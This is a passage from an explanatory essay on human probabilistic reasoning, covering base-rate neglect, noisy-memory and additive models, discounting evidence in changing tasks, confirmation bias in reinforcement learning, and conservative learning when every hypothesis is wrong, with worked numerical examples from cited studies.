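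Sundh and Denrell studied conjunctions, but a made-up version of the doctor's problem gives the same result. Suppose the doctor sees many diseases, whose base rates vary around an average of 2 per cent, and that knowing this is equivalent to having an earlier sample of 50 people with one case. (The base rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 49.) A Bayesian who knows this adds the earlier sample to the sample of 20 people. If the 20 include no cases, the Bayesian has one case in 70 and uses a base rate of 1.4 per cent.

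The table compares this Bayesian with three other doctors. The first treats the rate in the sample as the base rate. The second is a Bayesian with a poor prior, who thinks every base rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The third starts at 10 per cent and adds 8 points for each case found, using weights that suit these diseases. The last row gives the average Brier score for patients who test positive, across all possible samples.

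| Cases among 20 people | Face value | Bayesian, right prior | Bayesian, poor prior | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 28% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 19% | 44% | 18% |
| 2 | 47% | 26% | 56% | 26% |
| Brier score | 0.132 | 0.117 | 0.160 | 0.117 |

Adding clearly beats the face-value calculation. It ties with the right Bayesian to three decimal places because its answers are nearly the same, and no rule that uses the same sample can do better on average than the right Bayesian. The doctor with the poor prior does worst of the four, so allowing for uncertainty helps only if the doctor has a reasonable idea of what base rates are usually like.

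A doctor could even ignore the sample and always answer 14 per cent, the correct figure for an average disease. This scores 0.121, which is also better than taking the sample at face value. So ignoring a base rate estimated from very little data can improve accuracy, as long as one uses the usual base rate instead. A doctor who used the hit rate instead, and always answered 80 per cent, would do much worse, scoring 0.556.

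When the samples grow to 100 people each, the face-value calculation, which multiplies, is more accurate than the additive rule with these weights. New weights suited to the larger samples would make the additive rule more accurate again, but it can't stay more accurate indefinitely as the samples grow. Once the doctor knows the base rate exactly, the face-value calculation is the ideal Bayesian's calculation, and an additive rule can only approximate it.

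### The weights people actually use

Even if adding can be accurate, people may not use weights that make it so. Juslin and colleagues worked out the additive rule that comes closest to Bayes' rule when base rates and false-alarm rates lie anywhere between 0 and 50 per cent and hit rates between 50 and 100:

answer = 0.251 + 1.303 × base rate + 0.252 × hit rate − 1.406 × false-alarm rate.

Over this range its answers correlate at 0.95 with the exact ones. It does much worse for rare diseases. For the test described at the start, it gives 34 per cent instead of 14, and for a perfect test of a disease that half the population has, it gives 115 per cent.

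In this rule the base rate has about five times the weight of the hit rate, whereas people give the hit rate more weight. In their first experiment, Juslin and colleagues gave 30 students 18 diagnosis problems with numbers drawn from these ranges. The students saw each problem in three formats and could not use pencil and paper. The formats were the usual probabilities, odds, and the logarithms of the odds, which turn Bayes' rule into addition. In base-10 logarithms, the example above becomes −1.69 + 0.90 = −0.79.

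Half of the students learned only what each scale meant. With probabilities, their median answer was 70 per cent, while the median correct answer was 40 per cent and the median hit rate was 75 per cent. They gave the most weight to the hit rate, less to the base rate and, on average, none to the false-alarm rate. About a third of their answers repeated one of the numbers in the problem. Their errors were clearly larger than those of the best additive rule. With log odds, their median answer was 47 per cent.

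The other students also received an explanation of Bayes' rule with a worked example, which stayed in front of them.

| Exactly correct answers | Probabilities | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale explained | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| Bayes' rule explained as well | 3% | 53% | 85% |

The comparison between odds and log odds is the most informative, since both formats require people to combine just two numbers. When the students knew the rule, they found adding the numbers much easier than multiplying them. With probabilities, the explanation made the students more accurate, but they still seemed to add, though they had learned to subtract something for false alarms.

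In a second experiment, 36 students solved 180 problems and saw the correct answer after each one. They then solved 60 more without feedback. On those 60, the median error was 13.7 points for students who worked with probabilities, 2.1 for those who worked with odds and 1.2 for those who worked with log odds. During training, the probability group improved only until they were as accurate as the best additive rule allowed.

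This is good evidence that people find it hard to multiply probabilities, but whether everyone adds them instead is less certain. In the first experiment, an additive model with adjustable weights fitted the answers to the probability problems much better than a multiplicative one. But the additive model predicted probabilities and the multiplicative one predicted log odds, so their fits are hard to compare. When Juslin and colleagues used versions without adjustable weights, the additive model's advantage shrank. Among the students who knew Bayes' rule, answers correlated on average 0.69 with the best additive rule and 0.66 with the exact rule.

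Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, tested a wider range of problems and found two groups of people. An additive model best described the group that almost entirely ignored the base rate, and a Bayesian model best described the group that took almost full account of it. Few people gave the base rate a moderate weight, although an average over both groups would suggest that this was typical.

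### Discounting a belief that one holds imprecisely

Diagnosis problems state the base rate, but in other tasks the prior is the person's own belief from a moment ago. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022) studied such a task in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*. A box held either mostly blue or mostly green beads, in a ratio of 51:49, 60:40 or 90:10. Participants watched eight beads come out one at a time and, after each, moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was that the box was mostly blue or mostly green. The beads already drawn stayed on the screen. Each participant judged 55 boxes, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of keeping all of a $10 payment. The first study had 151 participants and the second 116.

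The researchers described each change of belief with the formula

new log odds = w₁ × old log odds + w₂ × evidence from the new bead.

Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. If w₁ is below 1, the person gives too little weight to the prior at every step, so the first bead loses influence each time another appears. Such a person ends up more confident in the right box if most of the beads favouring it come late in the sequence. They also never become certain. With the weights that Ashinoff and colleagues used in a simulation, 0.88 and 0.51, even an endless run of blue beads from a 60:40 box would not raise the person's belief above about 85 per cent.

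Participants varied widely, but w₁ tended to be below 1. They also gave higher final estimates when the same evidence came late rather than early. Ashinoff and colleagues suggest that people hold their earlier belief imprecisely and sensibly discount it for that reason. The data gave this some support: across all 267 participants, those with a lower w₁ were also less consistent when they saw the same beads again (a correlation of −0.46). Participants would also discount old beads if they suspected that the box might have changed, but the version of this explanation that the researchers considered did not predict the correlation.

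Suppose that log odds vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and a person recalls them with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The best weight for the recalled value is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, which gives an average squared error of 0.8, compared with 1 for the unadjusted value. Discounting can therefore make a person with imprecise recall more accurate, but still less accurate than an ideal Bayesian, who would recall the log odds exactly.

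The discount also has to move beliefs towards a sensible probability. Log odds of 0 mean a probability of 50 per cent, which suits the bead task because each box was equally likely at the start, but is far too high for rare diseases. In the earlier table, the Bayesian with the right prior distrusted a sample with one case in 20 and lowered the base rate from 5 to 2.9 per cent. Someone with the same distrust who raised the base rate towards 50 per cent would make the error larger.

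### Following probability theory with a noisy memory

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts offer a different explanation of people's errors. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) argue that people do follow probability theory, but with random noise. To judge how often something happens, a person counts remembered episodes in which it did. Each time, there is a small chance d of misreading the episode, so that a yes counts as a no or the reverse. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is

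P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP.

With d = 0.1, a probability of 0.02 becomes 0.116 on average and one of 0.98 becomes 0.884. Random errors in memory produce a systematic bias towards 0.5 because, when an event is rare, there are many more chances to misread a no as a yes than the other way round.

Costello and Watts looked for combinations of estimates in which this bias should cancel. Probability theory requires that

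P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Suppose the four true probabilities are 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6. With d = 0.1, the average estimates are 0.34, 0.50, 0.26 and 0.58. Three of them are wrong, but the first two still add up to the same total as the last two, 0.84. In data from two experiments, Costello and Watts found that people's estimates came very close to satisfying equations of this kind. They argue that if people relied on heuristics, there would be no reason for their errors to cancel in this way.

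However, weighted averaging can produce the same cancellation. In the model by Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues, people give more weight to the smaller probability when judging "A and B", and more to the larger when judging "A or B". If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 in both cases, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 give 0.34 for "and" and 0.46 for "or". These estimates add up to 0.80, as do the original probabilities, and the two sums are equal for any pair of probabilities. In the title of their reply to Costello and Watts, Nilsson, Juslin and Winman say that heuristics can produce surprisingly rational estimates.

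The theories differ more clearly about the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more probable than A alone. If people average, they should commit it for almost every pair of events unless noise hides it, so more noise should make it rarer. Costello and Watts predict that more noise should make it more common. In their simplest model the rate can't exceed 50 per cent, but Tversky and Kahneman found rates above 80 per cent in some cases. Costello and Watts attribute the higher rates to flaws in the original questions, and point to later experiments with rates of 10 to 50 per cent.

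Costello and Watts's first model covered only simple probabilities, and they stressed that their results did not show that people follow Bayes' theorem. *A model of conditional probability judgment* (Costello and Watts, 2016) extended the model to the probability of one event given another. Memory noise of this kind could make a person who applies Bayes' rule perfectly seem to neglect base rates. If the person estimates a 2 per cent base rate from memory with d = 0.05, the average estimate is 6.8 per cent. Applying Bayes' rule to that figure gives the patient with a positive test a 37 per cent chance of being ill, instead of 14 per cent.

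On this account, the error comes from noise, which only makes estimates less accurate. A person who knew how often they misread their memories could correct their estimate by calculating (0.068 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.02. In practice the correction would be less precise, because the number of misreadings varies from one attempt to the next. *The Bayesian Sampler* proposes instead that people's estimates lie closer to 0.5 because they make a Bayesian adjustment for having recalled only a few episodes, which can make the estimates more accurate.

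### When the base rate is well known

A hospital that has tested thousands of people knows how common a disease is among its patients. The main premise of the case for adding then doesn't hold, and neglecting the base rate makes judgements worse. In the first example, only 16 of the 114 people who test positive are ill. A doctor who takes the hit rate as the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease will expect about 91 of them to be ill.

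The experiments by Juslin and colleagues were of this kind, since the problems stated every number exactly, but participants may not have believed the numbers. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (2022) points out that someone who doubts the stated base rate, or remembers it vaguely, can appear to neglect it without having done so. This could excuse some answers that are a little too high. An answer of 80 per cent is harder to excuse, because with this test it would require believing that a third of the population has the disease.

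Experience does not necessarily teach people to multiply probabilities, even when they start with accurate ones and have a reason to care. Juslin describes studies of people who had bet on soccer games at least a couple of times a month for ten years or more. They converted betting odds into probabilities very accurately and allowed for the bookmakers' profit margin. But when the researchers added a likely result to a bet on an unlikely one, so that both had to come true, the bettors rated the combined bet as more probable than the original and were willing to pay more for it.

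## Holding on to a belief in a noisy or changing task

When the thing a person is judging can change, a surprising observation may mean that it has changed, or it may only be noise. The person has to respond to surprises enough to catch real changes without constantly changing their mind because of noise. In one such task, people seem to have ignored about a third of the evidence. This probably made them more accurate, because their own reasoning was noisy, but they were still much less accurate than an ideal Bayesian. People also learn more from outcomes that support their choices than from those that don't. In simulations this bias often raises earnings, but usually compared with a simple learning rule rather than an ideal Bayesian.

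### Two bags of marbles

In 2022 the neuroscientists Julie Drevet, Jan Drugowitsch and Valentin Wyart reported an experiment in which 30 people watched marbles appear on a screen, one at a time. After each marble, participants said whether the computer was drawing from a light bag or a dark one. The marbles were mottled discs of light and dark grey, each shown for a twelfth of a second. The researchers adjusted them for each person so that one marble in five looked as if it came from the wrong bag. The computer switched bags about once every 12 marbles on average, and participants knew that it would switch but not when.

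An ideal observer has to allow for a possible switch before each marble. If h is the probability of a switch and p is the current probability of the light bag, then the probability of the light bag just before the next marble is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h.

A marble that looks light then multiplies the odds of the light bag by 4 (0.8/0.2), and one that looks dark divides them by 4. Suppose h is 0.08 and the observer is 95 per cent sure of the light bag. Allowing for a switch lowers this to 88 per cent. A dark-looking marble lowers it to 64 per cent, and a second lowers it to 29 per cent, so the observer now answers "dark".

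Because the bag may have switched, the observer can never be more than 92 per cent sure before seeing the next marble. Two dark-looking marbles in a row are therefore always enough to change the answer, however many light ones came before. If the bag could never change, it would take ten dark-looking marbles to cancel ten light-looking ones.

The ideal observer was right 87.0 per cent of the time and participants 76.9 per cent. The ideal observer misread marbles too, so poor eyesight does not explain the gap. The rate of switching that best fitted participants' answers was the true one, so they seem to have judged it correctly. Drevet and colleagues concluded that people made random errors when they combined each new marble with what they already believed.

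A model with errors of this kind matched participants' accuracy of 76.5 per cent, but it changed its answer too often, after 20.1 per cent of marbles, compared with 14.6 per cent for participants and 14.1 per cent for the ideal observer. Something was keeping participants' answers steadier than would be expected from their noisy reasoning.

### Ignoring the unclear marbles

Drevet and colleagues compared five explanations. People might see marbles as closer to the colour they expect, fail to update at random moments, ignore marbles that look unclear, lean towards their previous answer, or sometimes repeat it blindly. All five would make answers steadier, but all except ignoring unclear marbles would also make people slower to notice a switch. People who ignored unclear marbles would still change their minds when they saw a clear one from the new bag. Only this explanation fitted the burst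 of changed answers straight after a switch. The best fit implied that participants ignored 32.5 per cent of the marbles.

A second experiment, with 30 new participants, used marbles at three levels of difficulty. In the fitted model, people ignored 33 per cent of the hardest marbles and 14 per cent of the easiest. People who were less confident when judging single marbles also seemed to ignore more of them (a correlation of 0.39). This supports the explanation well, but indirectly, because the researchers inferred what people ignored from the pattern of their answers.

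A rough calculation from the published model shows why ignoring marbles might help. With the average threshold from the first experiment, a person would read the clear marbles correctly about 89 per cent of the time and the unclear ones only 62 per cent. A clear marble should therefore change the odds by a factor of about 8 and an unclear one by a factor of 1.6, which are steps of 2.1 and 0.5 in natural logarithms. The random error in each update had a standard deviation of about 1.1 on the same logarithmic scale, so updating on an unclear marble would usually add more noise than information.

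A second reason is that the noisy model without the rule treated every marble as 80 per cent reliable, whether it was clear or not. Someone who drops the unclear marbles and trusts the rest more uses information that this model leaves out. A reasoner without noise could use that information better by giving unclear marbles a small weight instead of none. Drevet and colleagues also tried a version that gave unclear marbles less weight, which improved accuracy in simulations too but matched people's behaviour less well.

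In the simulations, ignoring unclear marbles made the noisy model up to 5.5 per cent more accurate. The best threshold discarded 41 per cent of marbles, and accuracy fell when more were discarded. Participants' scores followed a similar curve, with an estimated gain of 3.2 per cent at the best threshold. Both gains are relative to equally noisy reasoning that used every marble. Even if the noisy model's accuracy rose by a full 5.5 points, from 76.5 to 82 per cent, it would still be five points below the ideal observer's. Skipping some updates could also be justified in a Bayesian model that included the noise, because the model could be used to calculate which updates were likely to do more harm than good.

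Noise does not always favour a simpler rule. Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2022), in *Normative decision rules in changing environments*, studied how much evidence to collect before making a choice when the reward for being right changes along the way. They added noise to the optimal rule and to two simpler ones. When the reward rose partway through, the optimal rule still earned the most, because it waited for the higher reward.

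### When old evidence should count for less

To estimate something that never changes, a person should average all the observations. The estimate then moves only 1 per cent of the way towards the hundredth observation. If the quantity drifts, old observations go out of date. Suppose it moves by about 1 unit a day and each daily measurement is off by about 2 units. The best policy in the long run is to move the estimate 39 per cent of the way towards each new measurement. A measurement from ten days ago then has less than 1 per cent of the weight of today's.

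The same policy works badly if the quantity is fixed. The estimate would still be off by about 1 unit however long the person watched, while a plain average would be off by only 0.2 after 100 days. Pulcu and Browning (2025) write in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* that observations should have less influence when outcomes are noisy and more when the underlying process is changing. It is hard to tell noise from a change in the process.

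People often assume change where there is none. In *Human learning and decision-making in the bandit task*, Guo and Yu (2019) had 107 students play games of 15 tries, choosing each time among four fishing holes in a frozen lake. Each hole's chance of yielding a fish stayed the same throughout a game. A Bayesian model in which those chances could change at any moment predicted the students' choices better than one in which they were fixed.

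Suppose the average hole yields a fish on two tries out of three. A player catches a fish on each of the first three tries at one hole but not on the fourth. With the prior that was correct for one of the lakes, a Bayesian who knows that each hole's chance of yielding a fish is fixed estimates a 70 per cent chance on the next try, slightly better than the 67 per cent for an untried hole. If the player instead thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the hole changes between tries, the estimate falls to about 65 per cent, and the untried hole looks better.

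The students were also pessimistic. Guo and Yu asked 32 of them how good they thought the untried holes were, and in three of the four kinds of lake their average guess was too low. This pessimism partly made up for the first mistake. If the player in the example thinks the average hole yields a fish only half the time, the player estimates from the same four tries that the current hole yields one about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an untried hole, and so stays.

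Guo and Yu found this compensation in simulations of a lake where fish were plentiful and the holes differed a lot. A simulated player who wrongly expected the holes to change, and who chose better-looking holes more often without planning ahead, earned the most when its prior was too low. The students' pessimism was not at the most profitable level, but their mistakes partly cancelled out, and they earned only slightly less than the optimal player, who knew the prior and that the holes were fixed.

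### Jumps, drifts and outliers

How much to discount old evidence also depends on the kind of change. If the quantity drifts steadily, a person should correct their estimate by about the same fraction of each error. If it stays constant for long periods and then jumps, small errors are probably noise and call for little correction. A very large error probably means a jump, so the person should drop the old estimate and start again.

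People correct their errors differently for jumps and drift when they know which to expect. Researchers at the University of Oxford recently had 30 people track a target that jumped and another 30 track one that drifted, after explaining how each would move. People tracking the jumping target corrected a much larger fraction of the error when it was large, while for the others the fraction varied less with the size of the error. The Bayesian models for the two kinds of change showed the same difference.

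A large error may also come from a single faulty reading, an outlier, which calls for no correction. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (Shinohara, Morita and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to respond before knowing the cause of the error. Ordinary Bayesian updating changes the belief about the quantity and leaves the likelihood alone. The paper's "inverse Bayesian" method can also change the likelihood, by assuming that readings are noisier than before. After a surprise, the method prepares to make both the belief and the likelihood less certain by the same factor, and the next reading determines whether it keeps or drops this change.

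The researchers tested the method on simulated data with both jumps and outliers. None of the many settings they tried for a standard adaptive filter outperformed the method at both following jumps and staying steady after outliers. A simplified Bayesian model with advance information about the task followed jumps better than the method did, but was less steady after outliers. The tests involved no human participants, so they do not show that anyone reasons this way.

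Waiting for the next reading before deciding whether a quantity has changed is consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose a quantity has long been at 0, readings usually miss by about 1, and a reading of 10 arrives. Jumps and outliers each occur 5 per cent of the time and can land anywhere in a range of 40 units. A full Bayesian gives the two explanations equal probability at first. If the next reading is 10.3, a jump becomes about 100 times as likely as an outlier, and if it is 0.2, an outlier becomes more than 100 times as likely as a jump. A simplified model that keeps only a single estimate after each reading can't keep both explanations open.

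### Simple strategies and their errors

Statisticians usually expect simple methods to have more bias and less variance than complex ones. Eissa, Gold and colleagues (2022), in *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, found the reverse among people who used simple or complex strategies imperfectly. They showed 201 people 2, 5 or 10 balls drawn from one of two jars and asked which jar the balls came from. In the hardest version with unequal evidence, balls of the rare colour made up 20 per cent of one jar and 10 per cent of the other.

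Here a rare ball doubles the odds of the first jar, and a common ball multiplies them by 8/9. One rare ball therefore outweighs five common ones but not six. Some people seemed to use the simpler rule of choosing the first jar whenever they saw a rare ball. This rule gives the ideal answer for every sample of 2 or 5 balls. It goes wrong only when a sample of 10 contains exactly one rare ball, and following it perfectly would lower accuracy over the whole block by only about two percentage points.

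In this version, Bayesian models best described 55 per cent of participants, but many of these people gave the rare balls the wrong weight or favoured one jar from the start. Their answers tended to be consistent but biased. People who used simple rules had little bias, but their answers varied more in ways that the strength of the evidence did not explain. Eissa and colleagues measured bias and variance from the curve relating answers to evidence, so these are not the bias and variance that make up squared error. Across the whole group, people with more complex strategies tended to have both less bias and less variance, and the results don't show that the simple rules were more accurate.

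A strategy may also be simple because it has little memory. Ma and Hermundstad (2024), in *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions*, considered an animal that looks for food in two places whose chances of reward change over time. They listed every strategy with up to five internal states, where the current state is all the animal remembers of its past. The simplest sensible strategy needs two states, and it stays after a reward and switches places after a failure.

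Of the 268,536 possible strategies, 4,230 did better than this one. Only 58 of those had a structure obtainable by simplifying the Bayesian solution. An animal with a small memory therefore has many ways to do well that do not resemble Bayesian reasoning. But the Bayesian strategy with unlimited memory, which was not among the 268,536, still did best. Ma and Hermundstad had deliberately chosen a task in which it did much better than the two-state strategy.

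### Learning more from outcomes that support a choice

In a bandit task, people tend to learn more from outcomes that suggest they chose well. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with 20 people each. Participants chose repeatedly between two symbols that won or lost at different rates. In the second experiment, they also saw the outcome of the symbol they had not chosen.

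A common model of such learning gives each option a value and revises it after each outcome:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value).

An unbiased learner uses the same learning rate every time. Palminteri and colleagues found that two rates described people better. The higher rate applied when the chosen option did better than expected or the rejected option did worse, and the lower rate in the opposite cases.

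Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. A biased learner uses rates of 0.15 and 0.05, and an unbiased one uses 0.10. Both choose A three times and see both outcomes each time.

| Outcomes | Biased: A | Biased: B | Unbiased: A | Unbiased: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A wins, B loses | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| A loses, B wins | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| A loses, B wins | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.11 |

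In the second round, when A loses and B wins, the biased learner's value for A becomes 0.15 + 0.05 × (−1 − 0.15), or about 0.09. After three rounds, B has won twice and A once, but the biased learner still prefers A.

In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz simulated learners with and without confirmation bias and found that the biased ones could earn more. The bias helps largely because it exaggerates the gap between the values learners assign to the two options. Most of these models assume that people usually choose the better-looking option, and do so more reliably when that gap is large.

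For example, if A wins 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, their true average outcomes are 0.2 and −0.2. The unbiased learner's values settle around these figures. With a typical amount of randomness in its choices, it picks A about 83 per cent of the time (the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−4 × gap)), where the gap is A's value minus B's). If the biased learner sees both outcomes and comes to prefer A, its values settle around 0.64 and −0.64, and it picks A about 99 per cent of the time. It therefore earns more than the unbiased learner, even though its values are far from the true averages. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* likewise describes the bias as a source of over-optimistic expectations about rewards.

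The unbiased learner in this comparison is far from an ideal Bayesian. Its learning rate is constant, so it gives old outcomes less and less weight even though the chances of winning never change, and it often chooses the option with the lower estimated value. A Bayesian who knew that the chances were fixed could count wins. After 100 rounds with both outcomes shown, A would have more wins than B with a probability of more than 99 per cent, and the Bayesian would then choose A every time. The simulations therefore show that the bias can make up for other weaknesses of a simple learner.

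A Bayesian can also look biased when outcomes are ambiguous. *Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning* points out that interpreting an unclear outcome accurately requires using prior beliefs. If a good restaurant serves a dish that might be badly cooked or just unusual, it is reasonable to lean towards "unusual". But ambiguity can't fully explain the results of Palminteri and colleagues, whose participants saw clear wins and losses.

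### Learning alone and in groups

A learner who sees only the outcomes of its own choices benefits less from the bias, because it becomes too optimistic about both options. The table shows the average values it would settle on with the same learning rates of 0.15 and 0.05. The true gap is 0.40 in every row, so the unbiased learner would pick the better option about 83 per cent of the time.

| Chances of winning | True values | Biased learner's values | Gap | Picks the better option |
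|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | −0.40 and −0.80 | 0.13 and −0.50 | 0.63 | 92% |
| 60% and 40% | 0.20 and −0.20 | 0.64 and 0.33 | 0.30 | 77% |
| 90% and 70% | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.93 and 0.75 | 0.18 | 67% |

The bias helps when wins are rare and hurts when they are common. When both options usually win, optimism pushes both values towards the maximum of 1, and so closer together.

Other people can supply the missing information by trying the option a person rejected. In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024) used the three pairs of chances in the table to simulate groups of up to 20 learners who saw each other's choices and outcomes. Biased learners earned more than unbiased ones in most conditions. The exceptions were learners alone when the chances were 60 and 40 per cent, and learners alone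 or in very small groups when the chances were 90 and 70 per cent.

Larger groups helped biased learners but made little difference to unbiased ones. When the two options had chances of 90 and 70 per cent, unbiased learners ended up picking the better one 85 per cent of the time in pairs and 84 per cent in groups of five. Learners whose higher learning rate was nine times the lower one picked it 69 per cent of the time in pairs and 87 per cent in groups of five. When the higher rate was only three times the lower one, members of five-person groups picked it 95 per cent of the time.

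Strongly biased pairs did badly because their members often came to disagree. One learner settled on the better option, while the other chose almost at random or preferred the worse one. Each gave little weight to the other's wins, because those wins came from an option it had rejected. Such splits were rare in groups of five. Learners did best when the higher learning rate was two to three times the lower one, except in the condition where wins were rare, in which stronger biases did no harm.

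Bergerot and colleagues compared biased learners with unbiased ones and with learners who had the opposite bias, but not with an ideal Bayesian. Every learner in a group also saw every outcome accurately. People who hear mainly about others' successes, or mainly from those who agree with them, would not get the same correction.

### Slow corrections and false expectations

A learner that discounts bad news about its choice will be slow to notice when that choice stops being good. The biased learner that sees both outcomes has settled on A, valuing A at 0.64 and B at −0.64. Suppose the chances of winning now swap, so that B wins 60 per cent of the time. If wins and losses arrive in exactly their average proportions, an unbiased learner changes its preference after about seven rounds, and the biased one after more than 60. Luck would make these times vary, but the biased learner would usually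 lose many more rounds than the unbiased one.

In *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence*, Chierchia, Soukupová and colleagues (2022) tested 77 people aged 11 to 32 on tasks with and without such a reversal. Older participants were more accurate when the chances stayed the same, but their advantage was smaller when the chances reversed halfway through. When the researchers fitted learning models to the choices, they found that older participants chose less randomly but did not have a stronger confirmation bias. The age difference is therefore weak evidence that the bias itself improves performance, even though a bias that grew with age would be expected to produce the same pattern of accuracy.

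A strong enough bias can sustain a false belief even when the task doesn't change. Suppose a learner has a learning rate of 0.18 for outcomes that support its belief and 0.02 for outcomes that contradict it. A wins 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, but early luck leads the learner to prefer B. Its values then settle around 0.71 for B and −0.71 for A. It sees both outcomes in every round, but gives little weight to A's wins and B's losses. An ideal Bayesian with the same early luck would eventually find out that A was better.

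In *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026) produced false expectations of this kind in 111 people. Before feeling heat on the forearm, participants saw ten dots that supposedly showed how painful earlier participants had found it. The researchers had placed the dots at random, so the dots carried no information about the heat. Another task used videos of people in pain, and a third used a mentally tiring puzzle.

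When the dots were high, participants expected more pain or effort and reported feeling more. They then learned more from experiences that agreed with the dots than from those that did not. The effect faded only a little over three days and up to 72 trials per task. Trusting the dots was reasonable at first, because participants believed they were real ratings. With experience, a Bayesian learner should have learned that high and low dots meant the same thing. But the dots had changed how painful the heat seemed, so participants' own experience appeared to confirm what the dots had led them to expect.

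## Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

A Bayesian misled by early luck will recover as data accumulate, but only if the truth is among the hypotheses being considered. If none of them is true, the model is misspecified, and more data can make the Bayesian certain of something false. Three economists have proved that a learner who moves only part of the way to each Bayesian posterior can end up predicting better than a Bayesian who considers the same wrong hypotheses. The advantage disappears if the Bayesian also considers mixtures of those hypotheses.

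Misspecification is normal in applied statistics, where the likelihood almost never matches exactly how the data arose (Jewson, 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*). *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) gives examples from economics and daily life. In one, a firm estimates demand for its product but leaves out its competitors' prices. In another, a teacher judges the effects of praise and criticism without realising that a more ordinary performance usually follows an exceptional one, whatever the teacher does. Praise then seems to make students worse, and further experience does not correct the impression.

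### The closest wrong hypothesis

Suppose a coin lands heads two times out of three. A Bayesian considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 3/4 and that it is 1/4, and starts with equal belief in each. Every heads triples the odds in favour of 3/4, and every tails divides them by three. After 90 tosses with 60 heads and 30 tails, the odds are 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, to 1. The Bayesian is now practically certain that the chance of heads is 3/4 and will keep predicting 3/4.

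The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that this is what happens in general. Under certain conditions, a Bayesian with a misspecified model settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth, where "closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the true probability of an outcome x and H(x) is the probability under the hypothesis, the divergence is

D = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) / H(x)],

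summed over all outcomes. It is zero if the hypothesis is exactly right and positive otherwise. For the coin, the divergence is 0.017 for the 3/4 hypothesis and 0.384 for the 1/4 hypothesis. The difference, 0.366, is the amount that an average toss adds to the logarithm of the odds, so the closer hypothesis always wins in the end.

The closest hypothesis can still be a bad one. If the true chance of heads were 0.51, the Bayesian would eventually become certain that it was 3/4, because 0.51 is slightly closer to 3/4 than to 1/4. The Bayesian's expected Brier score would then be 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 per cent.

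The hypothesis that is closest in this sense may not be the most accurate by other measures. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and the two hypotheses put it at 1 per cent and 25 per cent. The Bayesian ends up certain of 25 per cent, although 1 per cent is nearer the truth and earns a better Brier score. The divergence heavily penalises a hypothesis for treating something as nearly impossible when it can happen. Jewson points out that this makes Bayesian conclusions sensitive to outliers.

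More data reduces the effect of a poor prior, but it generally does not fix a misspecified model, in which every hypothesis is wrong. With such a model, the Bayesian is not guaranteed the best expected accuracy.

### Moving only part of the way

In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) studied a rule that Ward Edwards and Lawrence Phillips had introduced in the 1960s to describe conservatism:

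new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian posterior.

The weight γ is 1 for a Bayesian and less than 1 for a conservative learner. If both start with equal belief in the two hypotheses about the coin, then after one heads the Bayesian raises the probability of the 3/4 hypothesis from 50 to 75 per cent. A conservative learner with a weight of 0.1 raises it to 52.5 per cent.

The main theorem concerns learners who give less and less weight to new observations. As long as the weight shrinks at a suitable rate, the learner's predictions converge to the best mixture of the hypotheses, again measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A mixture predicts as if someone picked one of the hypotheses at random before each observation. For the coin, the best mixture puts 5/6 on the 3/4 hypothesis and 1/6 on the 1/4 hypothesis, because

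5/6 × 3/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 2/3.

The conservative learner therefore ends up predicting heads with exactly the right probability, while the Bayesian predicts 3/4. The gain here is small, with an expected Brier score of 0.222 instead of 0.229. If the true chance were 0.51, the expected score would be 0.25 instead of 0.31. If it were 0.9, there would be no gain, because no mixture of 3/4 and 1/4 is closer to 0.9 than 3/4 is.

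The weights must add up to infinity, because otherwise the learner would practically stop learning and might never get away from its starting belief. They must also shrink to zero fast enough for chance variation to average out, which means somewhat faster than 1/ln(n), where n is the number of observations. Both 1/n and 1/√n meet these conditions, but 1/n² does not, because its sum is finite.

### Why the conservative learner stops at the mixture

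The table shows how one toss of the coin changes a Bayesian's belief in the 3/4 hypothesis. The last column gives the average posterior when heads comes up two times out of three.

| Current belief | Posterior after heads | Posterior after tails | Average posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

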